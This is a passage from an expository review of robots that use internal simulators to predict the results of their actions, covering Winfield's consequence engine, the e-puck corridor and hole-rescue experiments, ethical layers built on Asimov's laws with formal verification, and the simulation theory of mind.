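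In the abstract, what Hesslow calls anticipation is one way of providing a forward model. SIMNOS is another, and CRONOS did not have to learn it. But CRONOS is in one respect closer to Hesslow's theory than many later robots, because it used its senses to evaluate imagined results. A program that only compares predicted coordinates has nothing that corresponds to a simulated perception.

Simulating such a complicated body takes a lot of computing. *GPU-Powered Control of a Compliant Humanoid Robot*, a poster from the successor project ECCEROBOT, describes a plan to test many candidate movements at once in parallel copies of a simulator and send the best one to the robot's "muscles". To control the robot in real time, the copies would have to run faster than real time. However, Winfield (2014) reports in *Robots with Internal Models* that in 2012 the simulation ran at about a quarter of real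 time on a powerful workstation, so simulating a two-second reach would take about eight seconds.

### Failing safely

Wheeled robots are much easier to simulate. In *Use Your Illusion* (2006), Vaughan and Zuluaga had a mobile robot simulate itself to find out whether it could perform a task. A conventional planner searches a map of all the configurations the robot could be in. Drawing up this map requires a model of how the robot works, and their robot had no model of many of its internal processes. Simulation avoids this problem because a program can run the robot's controller in a simulated world and check the result without analysing the controller first.

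Vaughan and Zuluaga thought such rehearsal particularly useful for tasks with a high risk of robot "death", since a simulated failure provides a warning without destroying the robot. Their minimal system worked in simulation and on a real robot. Winfield considers it perhaps the first experimental demonstration of a robot that used a model of itself to anticipate and avoid unsafe actions.

Winfield's own design, the consequence engine, tests each of the robot's possible next actions in a simulator and reports the predicted results to the controller. In his example, a robot has a wall to its left and a deep hole straight ahead. The engine simulates four actions and predicts that if the robot goes left, it will hit the wall after 5 centimetres. If it goes straight on, it will fall into the hole after 10 centimetres. If it goes right, it will travel 20 centimetres safely, and if it stands still,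 it will be safe but get nowhere. The engine reports that the last two actions are safe, and the controller, which has the robot's destination, selects the move to the right.

The controller can run without the engine, and the engine only restricts the controller's choices. Winfield concludes that adding the engine cannot make a robot less safe. If the engine wrongly labels a safe action unsafe, the robot is more cautious than it needs to be. If it labels an unsafe action safe, the robot may carry it out, but it would have done the same without the engine.

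This argument overlooks the case in which both mistakes happen together. Suppose the engine wrongly predicts a collision on the right and also fails to notice the hole. The controller would have gone right, but now it can only stand still or drive straight on, and it may drive into the hole because going straight looks like progress. Caution can also be harmful, since a robot that stops in front of a moving trolley may get hit. The engine therefore makes a robot safer only if its predictions are good enough, which has to be tested by experiment.

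### Inside the consequence engine

*Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, by Christian Blum, Alan Winfield and Verena Hafner, describes a consequence engine for e-pucks, small wheeled robots with infrared sensors. It has seven main parts.

An object tracker supplies the position and heading of every robot, so each simulation starts from the current situation. The tracker was a commercial motion-capture system that followed reflective markers on top of the robots and broadcast their positions 15 times a second.

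The simulator has three modules. The robot model represents the bodies, sensors and motors of all the robots. The world model represents the walls. The third module runs the same controller code as the real robot. When a simulated robot comes close to a wall, its simulated infrared sensors respond and its controller turns it away, as a real robot's would. The simulator can therefore predict how robots will change course when they meet a wall or one another, which a program that only extended their current paths in straight lines could not do.

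The copied controller comes closest to fitting Hesslow's claim that the same machinery produces real and simulated behaviour. But the engine as a whole is a separate mechanism for making predictions, as in Grush's theory.

The simulator passes its predicted paths to the action evaluator, which labels each action safe or dangerous. An action is safe if no other robot comes within 0.22 metres of the equipped robot at any time during the simulation. Walls do not count. The safety logic then combines this label with the action's base value, a number that is higher for targets nearer the goal and slightly lower for targets away from the middle of the corridor. A typical rule is:

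value of a safe action = base value

value of a dangerous action = base value − 100 × highest base value

If the two best actions have base values of 3 and 2 and only the first is dangerous, its value falls to 3 − 300 = −297, so the last module, action selection, chooses the second. The penalty is so large that any safe action beats any dangerous one. But it is the same for a near miss as for a crash, so if every action is dangerous, the robot chooses the one with the highest base value, even if that is the most dangerous. Designers can substitute other rules, including ethical ones that take account of harm to people.

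### The corridor experiment

Blum and colleagues tested the engine in an arena 2.2 metres long and 1 metre wide. One robot had to travel 2 metres along it at up to 10 centimetres per second. Five e-pucks served as proxy humans in its way, driving straight ahead and turning only to avoid obstacles. The researchers compare them to people too absorbed in their phones to watch where they are going. They placed these five robots in random positions and directions at the start of each run.

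The equipped robot could choose among 18 target points, arranged in a grid of six by three. In each action, it headed for one of these points while using its infrared sensors to avoid obstacles. The points were about 40 centimetres apart, but the robot could change its target before reaching one. It made about two decisions a second, so it travelled at most 5 centimetres between decisions.

For comparison, the researchers also ran the robot without the engine. In these baseline runs, it drove straight towards the goal and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something. They used the same starting positions for both versions, and carried out 54 runs of each with real robots and 88 of each in simulation. Danger is the percentage of the run during which another robot was within 0.22 metres. The averages were:

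| Measure | Simulation, reactive | Simulation, with engine | Real robots, reactive | Real robots, with engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 22.3% | 0.3% | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Distance | 1.93 m | 2.45 m | 1.93 m | 2.65 m |
| Time | 25.3 s | 35.8 s | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |
| Internal simulations per decision | 0 | 8.6 | 0 | 9.1 |

Using the engine cut the share of each trip that the real robot spent in danger by a factor of about twelve. A longer trip could lower that share by itself, but the time in danger also fell, from roughly 5 seconds per trip to about 0.6. However, the robot travelled 37 per cent farther with the engine, took 61 per cent longer and ran more than 500 internal simulations on a typical trip.

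The experiment does not separate the benefit of predicting from the benefit of sensing farther, so it does not settle Brooks's view that a robot can usually do without a model if it looks often enough. The reactive robot's infrared sensors had a range of a few centimetres, so another robot could be well inside the 22-centimetre safety zone before they detected it. The robot with the simulator received the other robots' positions from the motion-capture system. A fairer test would have given the reactive robot the same positions and had it steer away from any robot that came within, say, 30 centimetres, without simulating anything.

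The measure of danger also favoured the equipped robot. The reactive robot generally avoided actual collisions, but the experiment counted any approach within 22 centimetres as dangerous. According to Blum and colleagues, the reactive robot's danger rises almost in proportion to the safety distance. The equipped robot can avoid nearly all danger until the safety zone becomes too large to fit between the other robots, and then it fails. In preliminary tests, a distance of 0.2 metres was just below this limit. With a safety distance of 5 centimetres, the reactive robot would have looked much safer, leaving less danger for the engine to reduce.

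Even so, the task was difficult, because the equipped robot had to fit a safety zone 44 centimetres across, nearly half the width of the corridor, between five moving robots. It managed this partly because it predicted how those robots would bounce off the walls and avoid each other.

### Thirty futures in half a second

Slides by Winfield (2015), in *From robot swarms to ethical robots*, set out how much simulation the robot can afford. The simulator, Stage, runs at about 600 times real speed, and the engine has half a second for each decision. In half a second it can therefore simulate 300 seconds. If each action has to run for 10 seconds, this is enough for 30 actions:

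30 actions × 10 s ÷ 600 = 0.5 s

An ordinary laptop did all this computing and communicated with the robots over a wireless network. ECCEROBOT's simulator was reported to run at a quarter of real time, and at that speed the same 30 simulations would take 20 minutes.

A fast e-puck travels about a metre in ten seconds, which gives it room to get out of the way. Looking farther ahead takes more computation and is not always better. With a horizon of 20 seconds, the robot could test only 15 actions, and the predictions would be less accurate towards the end. Over a long enough period, almost every path brings the robot close to another robot, so a robot that looked very far ahead would classify every action as dangerous. Johansson and Balkenius similarly found in 2008 that robots in a simulated task did best with an intermediate prediction time.

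In the corridor, the engine adjusted how far ahead it simulated each action separately, between 7.5 and 15 seconds. If an action proved safe, the engine simulated it for 50 per cent longer at the next decision. If it proved dangerous, the engine shortened the simulation by 20 per cent and ran it again at once. An action that led to danger after 14 seconds could therefore fail a 15-second test and then pass a 12-second one. This is sensible because the robot will make nearly 30 more decisions before those 14 seconds are over.

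To save more time, the engine ignored target points and robots outside an "attention area" around the robot. The area extended less far behind the robot than in front because the robot was usually moving away from whatever was behind it. The researchers say the same is often true of attention areas in prey animals. Ignoring everything outside the area reduced the number of simulations to about nine per decision, half the number of points on the grid. By the same arithmetic as before, nine simulations take less than a quarter of a second even if each covers the full 15 seconds.

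### Choosing one action and sticking to it

In each simulation, the robot heads for the same target the whole time. The real robot can change its target at every decision, so its possible futures form a tree that branches twice a second. The following table shows how long it would take to simulate every branch if the robot could choose among 18 targets at the start of each stage of a 10-second future:

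| Stages | Possible futures | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.3 s |
| 2 | 324 | 5.4 s |
| 3 | 5,832 | 97 s |
| 4 | 104,976 | 29 min |

A choice every half second gives 20 stages and about 10²⁵ futures, and simulating them all would take around half a million times the age of the universe. A program can save some time by simulating shared beginnings only once, but two stages still take 2.85 seconds to compute, almost six times the time available. Blum and colleagues therefore simulated only one path for each initial action, which they call depth-only search.

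This search misses any plan that depends on changing direction. Suppose another robot is about to cross the corridor from left to right. The best plan may be to go left after it has passed, but "wait two seconds, then go left" is not on the list. The engine tests going left for the whole time and finds that this leads to danger. It may also reject a good first move because of a danger eight seconds away, even though the robot would have plenty of time to turn aside.

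Deciding frequently makes up for some of this. If the robot holds back now because going left is dangerous, it can test going left again half a second later, and eventually the way will be clear. The robot may end up taking the same actions it would have planned. But deciding again does not help if an action looks safe for ten seconds and leads into a gap that then closes. To foresee that, the robot would have to compare longer and more varied plans.

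Blum and colleagues call their method a valid simplification when the simulated controllers have no memory, so that a robot's actions depend only on its current situation. They acknowledge that it would not scale well to robots with more complex behaviour, and suggest sampling possible futures at random instead of working through a fixed list. Adding more e-pucks of the same kind would be much easier, because each extra robot adds little computation to a simulation.

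### The reality gap

Because no simulator matches reality exactly, Blum and colleagues measured the error by letting six robots drive around the arena for 489 seconds while the simulator kept predicting where they would go. The error grew as the simulator predicted further ahead, even relative to the distance travelled. The exception was very short predictions, where the measurement itself was unreliable.

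Most of this error probably came from the tracking system, whose coordinates were rotated by about 3 degrees relative to the arena. This gave the simulator the wrong starting positions, which would lead even an excellent simulator to make bad predictions. At 1 metre from the centre, the rotation puts a wall about 5 centimetres out of place, so simulated robots turned away from it too early or too late.

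The engine limited its prediction errors by discarding its old predictions and starting again from new measurements twice a second. Hoffmann suggested the same remedy for his robot. Predictions also improved as two robots approached each other, because a possible collision was then only a second or two away.

The runs in simulation give another measure of the gap. The same simulator served as both the robot's internal model and the "real" world, so the robot's predictions should have been almost perfect. The simulated robot was in danger 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent for the real one. Imperfect predictions and tracking therefore seem to have multiplied the time in danger by about six, although it remained far below that of the reactive robot. The reactive robot took 25.3 seconds to cover the same distance in simulation and 19.6 in reality, so the simulated robots also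 differed from real ones in speed.

Simulated robots also sometimes got stuck on walls, probably because their infrared sensors were too weak. The researchers could not correct this without making the robots' paths less realistic. It happened in 10 to 20 per cent of simulated runs, and they left those runs out of their analysis. Real robots did not get stuck, because slight irregularities in their movements and sensor readings, which the simulation did not reproduce, freed them.

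The gap would probably be much wider outside the laboratory. A hospital robot would have to use its own cameras to find people, and these are less precise than motion capture and cannot see round corners. Processing the images would also use computing power that the simulator needs. Finally, the equipped robot in the corridor had the other robots' actual control program, but nobody can supply such a program for a nurse or a patient.

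Blum and colleagues reply that simple rules describe some human behaviour quite well, such as walking along a pavement or escaping in a panic. They present the experiment as a proof of concept, not a solution to the problem of moving safely among people. Their engine also treated the other robots as making no predictions of their own. Two robots with such engines might keep dodging in the same direction, as people sometimes do when they meet in a corridor.

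Winfield had already described the choice between speed and accuracy as the main difficulty, because a very detailed simulation may finish too late and a crude one may predict the wrong thing. He suggested that a robot could adjust the simulation's detail to the hazard, or start simulating only when it senses something moving nearby, and slow down to give itself time. The rest of the robot's design also matters, because a robot that can see a hazard from farther away has more time to simulate.

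### Checking plans and trying out chairs

Robots have also used simulators to check plans made by other software. In 2015, Rockel, Konečný and colleagues combined a physics simulator with a task planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions from symbolic descriptions of the world. A symbol such as "cup on tray" leaves out how the cup will move when the tray does, and that movement may determine whether the plan succeeds. Their simulator predicted the results and duration of actions. They called this functional imagination, a term they took from Marques and Holland.

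*Internal Simulation for Autonomous Robot Exploration of Lava Tubes* (2018) describes a robot that explores caves like those astronauts might one day live in. Before the robot follows a planned path, an on-board simulator tests whether it can do so. Nobody can model an unexplored cave in advance, as was possible with the e-pucks' corridor, so the robot builds a model of its surroundings as it goes. It still needs a highly realistic model of its own body. The researchers tested the system in a real lava tube. Because cave walls do not move, the simulator can take longer to make each prediction than it could in a busy corridor.

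A simulator is also useful after the robot has acted. In *A Cognitive Robot Architecture Based on 3D Simulator of Robot and Environment*, Chella and Macaluso describe Cicerobot, a guide at the archaeological museum in Agrigento, Sicily. Its simulator generates the sensations the robot should be having, and the robot compares them with its actual ones. Alan Millard and colleagues have used a similar comparison to detect faults in groups of robots. A robot with a broken wheel, for example, will drift away from the path the simulator predicts for a healthy one. This method works only if the simulator's ordinary errors are smaller than the effects of the fault.

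More recent robots simulate what they could do with an unfamiliar object. The robot arm in *Prepare the Chair for the Bear! Robot Imagination* (2023) scans a chair it has never seen and simulates the positions in which the chair would rest stably. It turns the chair over to scan the hidden parts and complete its model. The arm simulates sitting to find out which way up the chair should go and how someone could sit on it. Chirikjian Lab has used the method to seat a teddy bear on a chair and to predict how tools can hang. This approach treats a chair as something that an agent can sit on stably, much as Hoffmann's dead ends were whatever his robot could not get through.

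Gan (2025), in *Imagination-Based Artificial Intelligence*, reviews systems that recognize what objects can be used for by simulating them internally. These systems perform about as well as ones based on deep learning, need less data, and are easier to explain. One likely reason they need less data is that a physics simulator already includes gravity and solid surfaces, which a neural network has to learn from examples. So far they cover only a limited range of tasks, and a simulator that models chairs well may not model cloth or soup well. Building a good simulator also takes a lot of work, as Columbia Engineering notes in describing robots that learn to simulate their own bodies by watching themselves on video.

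## Scoring the simulated outcomes and choosing an action

A robot's simulator can predict that a person will fall into a hole, but the robot also needs a way to value each predicted outcome before it can decide whether to act. Shanahan's robot used "reward" and "punish" neurons for this, and the corridor experiment used the safety distance. Both robots considered only outcomes for themselves. If outcomes for people also count, the designer has to decide how to weigh one party's safety against another's, and whether a person's order outweighs either.

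In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) recalls that until 2014 he thought it impossible to build a robot that chooses its actions by ethical rules. He changed his mind by thinking about someone who is about to walk into a hole in the pavement because they aren't looking. A bystander who steps in has to be well-meaning, but also has to predict where that person will be in a few seconds, which the consequence engine could already do.

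### A robot that gets in the way

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, begin with a robot and a person who are both near a hole. The robot has four possible actions. Each predicted outcome gets a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with 4 for a low-speed collision:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
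| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

A robot that considered only its own safety would go left or stand still. Under the paper's rule, the robot first compares the person's scores across the actions. If they are all the same, it picks an action that is safe for itself. If they differ, it picks the action with the lowest score for the person. In this case it moves ahead right and bumps into the person before she reaches the hole.

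Adding the two scores selects the same action, because ahead right totals 8 and every other action totals at least 10. But if a collision scored 6 for each party, ahead right would total 12, and a robot that added the scores would stand still and let the person fall. The paper's rule would still send it ahead right. That rule has the opposite weakness, because any difference in the person's scores, however small, overrides the robot's scores. It would send the robot into the hole to lower the person's score from 1 to 0.

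Winfield and colleagues point out that their rule resembles the first law of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbids a robot to injure a person or allow a person to come to harm through inaction. They do not claim that an ethicist would call their robot ethical.

They tested the idea with e-pucks in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a "virtual hole" 60 centimetres square. Robot A had the consequence engine and the hole's location. Robot H, the proxy human, did not have the location, but it turned away from anything its infrared sensors detected nearby. Robot A could therefore drive in front of H to turn it away from the hole.

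A could choose among 30 destinations, too many for a handwritten table, so a formula calculated the scores. One term favoured destinations near A's goal. A second, stronger term applied only when the simulation showed another robot in danger, and favoured destinations near that robot. The program then accounted for the danger each action would bring to every robot. According to the paper, the second term was not strictly necessary but made A react much faster. This term also built in the designers' assumption that approaching a robot in danger is a good idea, so A's rescues did not follow from predicted outcomes alone.

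On its own, A avoided the hole every time. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route and got in the way. H then turned aside, and A went on to its goal. This worked in every run. The researchers then added a second proxy human, H2, so that two robots were heading for the hole from equal distances. In 33 runs, A saved at least one of them in 19 (about 58 per cent) and both in 3 (9 per cent). In the other 14, it saved neither.

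### The Ethical Layer

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the work to NAO humanoid robots, about 60 centimetres tall, and added Asimov's other two laws. They put the simulation and scoring into a separate Ethical Layer, which checks what the ordinary controller proposes. They think people probably make moral decisions with the same mechanisms as other decisions, but a separate layer can act as a last check before the robot moves, and engineers can test it on its own.

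The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and contained two small tables, A and B. The researchers designated one of them as dangerous. Four overhead cameras tracked both robots. The proxy human walked at up to 3 centimetres per second and the ethical robot at up to 8, which gave the ethical robot more chances to catch up.

About once a second, the ethical robot's program worked out where the proxy was going. The proxy always turned its head towards its goal, so the program picked whichever of the two tables was closest to the direction of the proxy's gaze. It then listed up to five places where the ethical robot could go: the two tables and three points along the proxy's expected path. It dropped any place that the ethical robot could not reach before the proxy, and if the proxy was standing still, it considered only the tables. Vanderelst and Winfield defend the short list by citing a study suggesting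 that people weigh no more than two or three strategies at a time.

For each place on the list, the layer simulated both robots walking in straight lines at their current speeds. If they came within half a metre of each other, it assumed that both would stop, as their real collision avoidance would make them do. Each robot's predicted final distance from the dangerous table, d, in metres, then gave its safety:

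safety = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25)))

At the dangerous table, d is 0 and exp(2.5) is about 12.2, so safety is 1/13.2, or 0.08. At half a metre it is 1/(1 + 0.082), or 0.92, and at one metre it is 0.999. The curve climbs steeply around a quarter of a metre and is almost flat beyond half a metre. The layer classes the proxy as in danger if its safety is 0.75 or less, which means within about 36 centimetres of the table. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants 10 and 0.25 arbitrarily and found that other values gave similar results.

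In reality, both robots also stopped half a metre from the table they were walking to. The function gives that distance a safety of 0.92, so the proxy would have been safe without any help. The simulation left out this stop and placed the proxy at the table itself. A simulator that included the stop would not have predicted any danger.

### Testing the order of the laws

The layer also gives each action an obedience value of 1 if it carries out the proxy's order, −1 if it disregards the order and 0 if there is no order. The rule that combines these values uses the number 0.75 twice, first as the danger threshold and then next to the obedience value. Read as a weight on obedience, it gives:

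if the proxy's safety is above 0.75: desirability = robot's safety + 0.75 × obedience

if the proxy's safety is 0.75 or less: desirability = proxy's safety

Vanderelst and Winfield tested the order of the laws in four experiments. In the first, the ethical robot's own goal was the dangerous table and the proxy stood still. In the second, the proxy ordered it to go to the dangerous table. In the third, the proxy walked towards the dangerous table while the robot was heading for the safe one. The fourth was the same, except that the proxy had ordered the robot to go to the safe table. The following scores count anything at least a metre from the dangerous table as completely safe:

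| Experiment | Action the laws require | Its desirability | Main alternative | Its desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | Go to the safe table | 1.00 | Go to the dangerous table | 0.08 |
| 2. Obedience | Obey | 0.08 + 0.75 = 0.83 | Go to the safe table | 1.00 − 0.75 = 0.25 |
| 3. Human safety | Intercept the proxy | 1.00 | Let it walk on | 0.08 |
| 4. Human safety against obedience | Intercept the proxy | 1.00 − 0.75 = 0.25 | Obey and let it walk on | 0.08 |

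The required action scores highest in all four experiments. Subtracting 0.75 instead of using it as a weight would change the robot's choice in the fourth, because interception would score 1 − 1 − 0.75 = −0.75 and the robot would let the proxy walk into danger. In that experiment, the real robot intercepted the proxy and then carried out the order. It also behaved as the laws require in the other three experiments, with five trials of each.

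The formula puts the laws in this order only because of the numbers in it, so a reader of the program has to do the arithmetic to see the order. In the second experiment, obeying scores 0.08 plus the weight and disobeying scores 1 minus the weight, so the robot obeys if the weight is above 0.46. With a weight of 0.4, it would refuse to walk into danger, and the third law would outrank the second.

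According to the 2017 paper, the layer overrides the robot's current goal only if the best action beats the next best by at least 0.2, so that noise in the scores does not make the robot keep switching. Applied literally, this rule would have spoiled two of the experiments. In the fourth, interception scores at most 0.25 and obeying scores 0.08, so the gap is at most 0.17. In the third, two good interception points could have scores too close for the layer to choose either. If one leaves the robot half a metre from the dangerous table and the other leaves it a metre away, they score 0.92 and 1.00, a gap of 0.08, so the robot would walk on to its own goal.

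An earlier version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield's *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), compares the best action with the worst, which solves both problems. In the fourth experiment, the worst action is to walk to the dangerous table. If the robot gets there first, the proxy stops half a metre away and counts as safe, while the robot is in danger and has disobeyed. This scores 0.08 − 0.75 = −0.67, 0.92 below interception. Since the real robot did intercept the proxy, its program probably made this comparison. But requiring a margin between the best and worst actions does little to prevent switching, because one very bad option is enough to meet it, however close the two best options are.

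The 2016 version also treated orders differently from the 2017 version, which gives obedience a value of its own. In the 2016 version, once the proxy had given an order, only the proxy's safety counted. In the second experiment the proxy was safe whatever the robot did, so every action had the same score and the layer did not stop the robot from walking to the dangerous table.

In both versions, a rescue ends when the proxy stands still. The layer then treats the proxy as having no goal and being out of danger, and the robot leaves. That was good enough for the proxy, but a person might simply wait for the robot to go and then walk on.

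### Two proxies to save

The same software could handle two proxies walking to two dangerous tables. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes five trials in which the ethical robot started midway between the tables. In three of them, it set off towards one proxy and then turned to save the other, and Winfield calls the robot "pathologically indecisive".

The layer makes a new decision every second and keeps no record of the last one. With two proxies, it adds their safety values. Leaving aside the robot's own safety, saving either proxy scores about 1.08 and saving neither scores 0.15. Suppose saving the left proxy scores 1.08 and saving the right one scores 1.07. A slight stumble or a small tracking error can reverse that order a second later. The gap between the best and worst actions is still more than 0.9, so the layer enforces whichever rescue scores higher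 at that moment.

The robot loses time whenever it switches from one proxy to the other. If it walks towards one for five seconds and then takes five seconds to come back, both proxies have moved 30 centimetres closer to danger. The e-puck, which made a new decision every half second, had the same problem. In one run that Winfield recounts in his 2025 talk, it could easily have reached H2, but it kept switching between the proxies and both ended up in the hole. When it did save one, it was often because the proxies had started at slightly different times or places, so the engine detected one danger before the other.

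A small amount of memory would help. The program could store its current target, i, and switch to another target, j, only if

desirability(j) > desirability(i) + 0.2

At the start, the robot could choose between equal rescues at random. The difference between 1.08 and 1.07 would then no longer matter, but if the proxy it was heading for became impossible to save, that rescue's score would drop sharply and the robot would turn to the other. The size of the margin is a compromise, because a robot with a very large one would keep chasing a proxy it could no longer reach.

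Committing to one choice would stop the robot from dithering, but it wouldn't settle whom the robot should save. Winfield and colleagues deliberately gave their e-puck no rule for choosing because they considered the choice an ethical one and not a matter for engineers alone. Their caution is understandable, but without a rule, the robot's choice depended on noise. In 14 of the 33 runs, the result was worse than if the robot had picked a proxy by coin flip and stuck with it, provided it could have reached either one in time.

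Vanderelst and Winfield also tried two proxies that walked at different speeds. The robot always saved the slower one, although it could have saved both by first stopping the faster one, which would reach danger sooner. Its designers had not foreseen this behavior and admit that people could regard it as unethical. They explain that the layer looks for the best single action. Stopping one proxy and then the other is not on its list of actions, just as the corridor robot could not consider waiting before it turned left. Either rescue alone saves one proxy, so the robot chooses between them based on small differences.

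One of those differences may come from the scoring. In the 2016 version, a score above 0.75 means nobody is in danger, and the layer then adds the robot's own safety. With two proxies, saving one already gives a score of 1.08, so the layer would treat both as safe. It would then favor intercepting whichever proxy the robot could stop farther from danger, which is likely to be the slower one. Commitment would not correct this, because the program would need a separate threshold for each person and the ability to simulate two rescues in a row.

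### Rules instead of scores

Other researchers have expressed robots' ethical rules in logic. Ronald Arkin, who works on military robots, proposed an ethical governor that checks a plan before the robot carries it out and forbids it if it violates a constraint. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues developed a logical language for expressing obligations, prohibitions and beliefs. They used it with a NAO robot that guards a prisoner of war and has to choose whether to hit back when attacked. They argue that the robot's underlying software must be able to detect a conflict between self-defence and its duties towards prisoners, and put the duties first.

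Vanderelst and Winfield present simulation as an addition to these approaches. A robot can apply a rule against letting people come to harm only if it can predict whether harm will follow, which a simulation allows it to do. It still needs the rule to determine which simulated outcomes are unacceptable. But a governor that only forbids plans cannot organize a rescue. If the controller proposes "go to B" and "stand still", and the proxy falls into the hole either way, the robot needs a way to generate a third option.

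Logic can also be used to prove things about a robot's choices. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the e-puck's consequence engine for a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of another program and tests whether a property always holds. They replaced the weighted scores with a strict order. Their engine first keeps only the actions that are least bad for humans, then, among those, the ones least bad for the robot. As *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains, the engine takes into account how severe an outcome is and who suffers it.

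The first test used a five-by-five grid containing the robot, two humans and a hole. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that no human ever fell into the hole, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the human. It did prove that if the robot believed a human was in danger and believed it had a safe path to that human, the human never fell in.

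A second tool calculated probabilities for the same grid. One human never fell into the hole, but the other fell in about 72 per cent of the time. The calculation was correct for the grid, but the result was very different from the one with real e-pucks because the grid differed too much from the arena. In the grid, the robot could reach any square in a single step, and its first move always took it to a far corner, with the hole between it and the second human.

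Dennis and colleagues then tested the engine without a grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four. The engine chose an action that put the human in the hole only when all the other actions did so too.

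Dennis and colleagues also proved that if the engine chose an action that put the robot in the hole, every alternative either did the same or harmed a human, if only by a collision. The engine would therefore destroy the robot to spare someone a slight bump. They acknowledge that their language cannot express exceptions for such cases. It also cannot be used to identify actions that are harmless now but will leave the robot with only bad options later. The proofs cover what the engine chooses given its predictions, so they hold even if the predictions are wrong.

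### The same experiments with ordered rules

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, combined the two approaches on real NAO robots. They kept the simulator but dropped the single score, which they thought too hard for people to understand and for a model checker to handle. Their program first compares two actions by how close each brings the human to danger. If both are good enough, for example because both keep the human at least 1.5 metres from the dangerous object, it compares how well they carry out the human's order. If they are still equal, it compares how safe they are for the robot.

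This removes the difficulty with the fourth experiment. Interception wins at the first comparison, so the program never considers the order, and no weight has to be large enough to keep the laws in the right priority. The program still depends on numbers, because thresholds determine when it moves from one law to the next, but each threshold has a plain meaning that people can inspect. The program also records its beliefs, comparisons and choices, so an investigator can later find out why the robot acted as it did. It simulates the actions that the ordinary controller suggests and proposes interception points only if all of those actions would leave the human in danger.

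Bremner and colleagues repeated the four experiments, and the robot again followed the laws, although they report only one representative trial of each. In a fifth experiment they added a rule for choosing between equally ethical actions. If the human is still far from danger, the robot prefers a place it can reach early enough to wait there. Without this rule, the simulator's errors in predicting walking times had made the robot approach the proxy from the side. With it, the spare time made up for these errors, which a better ethical rule could not have done, and the robot was standing on the proxy's path when the proxy arrived.

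When the program had two actions to compare, proving that it respected each law took less than a minute. With three actions, the researchers gave up after a week. They then assumed that if one action is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is also better than the third. With that assumption, each proof took between 64 and 77 hours and covered about 1.7 million states. They consider three actions enough because the layer generates three interception points, but in the rescue experiments the robot compared five options, because it also considered the two tables.

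### Where the values come from

None of these systems works out for itself what is good or bad. Their designers chose Asimov's laws because the laws are simple and well known, but they all say the laws are unsuitable as a real code of ethics. Vanderelst and Winfield expect that practical robots will need narrower rules for particular jobs. They discuss Michael and Susan Anderson's robot, which reminds patients to take their medicine. The robot should accept a patient's refusal if the benefit of the medicine and the harm of missing it are both below a set level. The Ethical Layer could apply such a rule, but a simulator of walking robots cannot predict the effects of a missed pill, so a health worker or a database would have to supply that prediction.

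An article in Scientific American suggests replacing fixed laws with a general measure called empowerment, roughly a person's ability to act and affect their surroundings. Opening a locked door for someone raises it, restraining them lowers it temporarily, and seriously injuring them may remove it. A robot that tries to preserve people's empowerment would normally avoid pushing anyone but could push someone out of the way of a falling object. It would have a reason to block a person's path to a hole and, unlike under Asimov's first law, a reason not to block people needlessly. This approach would also require much more of the simulator, which would have to predict what people could do as well as where they will end up.

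In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) warn that the mechanism that lets a robot protect people can also be used for harm. Because of this risk, Winfield has since come to doubt whether robots such as driverless cars should have this mechanism, as he explains in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*.

Research has continued mainly in logic and proof. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) still uses the NAO rescue as an example, with a planner that suggests interception points and a governor that ranks them by Asimov's laws. A post dated 1 December 2026, linked from Winfield's *How ethical is your ethical robot* on Robohub, reports on a tutorial about formal ethical agents and robots. Winfield has turned to rules for the people who build robots, and he discusses new standards for ethics and transparency in Robohub's *Robot Talk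 Episode 148* (2026). In his 2025 talk, he said that no robot outside the laboratory yet made ethical decisions of this kind and that none was likely to for some years.

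## Predicting other agents by simulating them

The Ethical Layer inferred a proxy human's destination from its gaze direction and modelled its path there as a straight line. This worked because the proxy never changed course on its own. A nurse pushing a trolley may stop to answer a patient or go back for a forgotten chart. To predict this, a robot needs some model of what she wants and believes. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how people make such predictions. Their two main answers, theory-theory and the simulation theory of mind, correspond roughly to two ways of programming a robot.

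### Knowing how minds work, or having one

Suppose the nurse wants to take her trolley to the ward and believes the left corridor is clear. Almost anyone would predict that she will turn left. According to theory-theory, they apply the rule that people normally do what they believe will get them what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes knowledge of such rules as usually tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to state it. Some theory-theorists think children discover the rules by testing hypotheses against evidence, as scientists do. Others think much of this knowledge is innate.

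Some of the best evidence for theory-theory comes from children. Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, notes that two-year-olds understand that other people can want different things from them, but that children take at least another year to understand that people can believe different things. Children have their own desires and beliefs at both ages, so if they were using their own minds as models, both kinds of understanding should appear at about the same time. Children who are learning rules, however, may well learn about desires first.

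The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed the simulation theory of mind in 1986, and Alvin Goldman soon became one of its main defenders. In their view, we can predict what someone will do by feeding that person's desires and beliefs into our own decision-making, without any rules about how desires and beliefs lead to action. An engineer can likewise predict how an aeroplane will behave by testing a model of it instead of calculating from aerodynamic theory. People don't need to build a model, because they can use their own minds as one.

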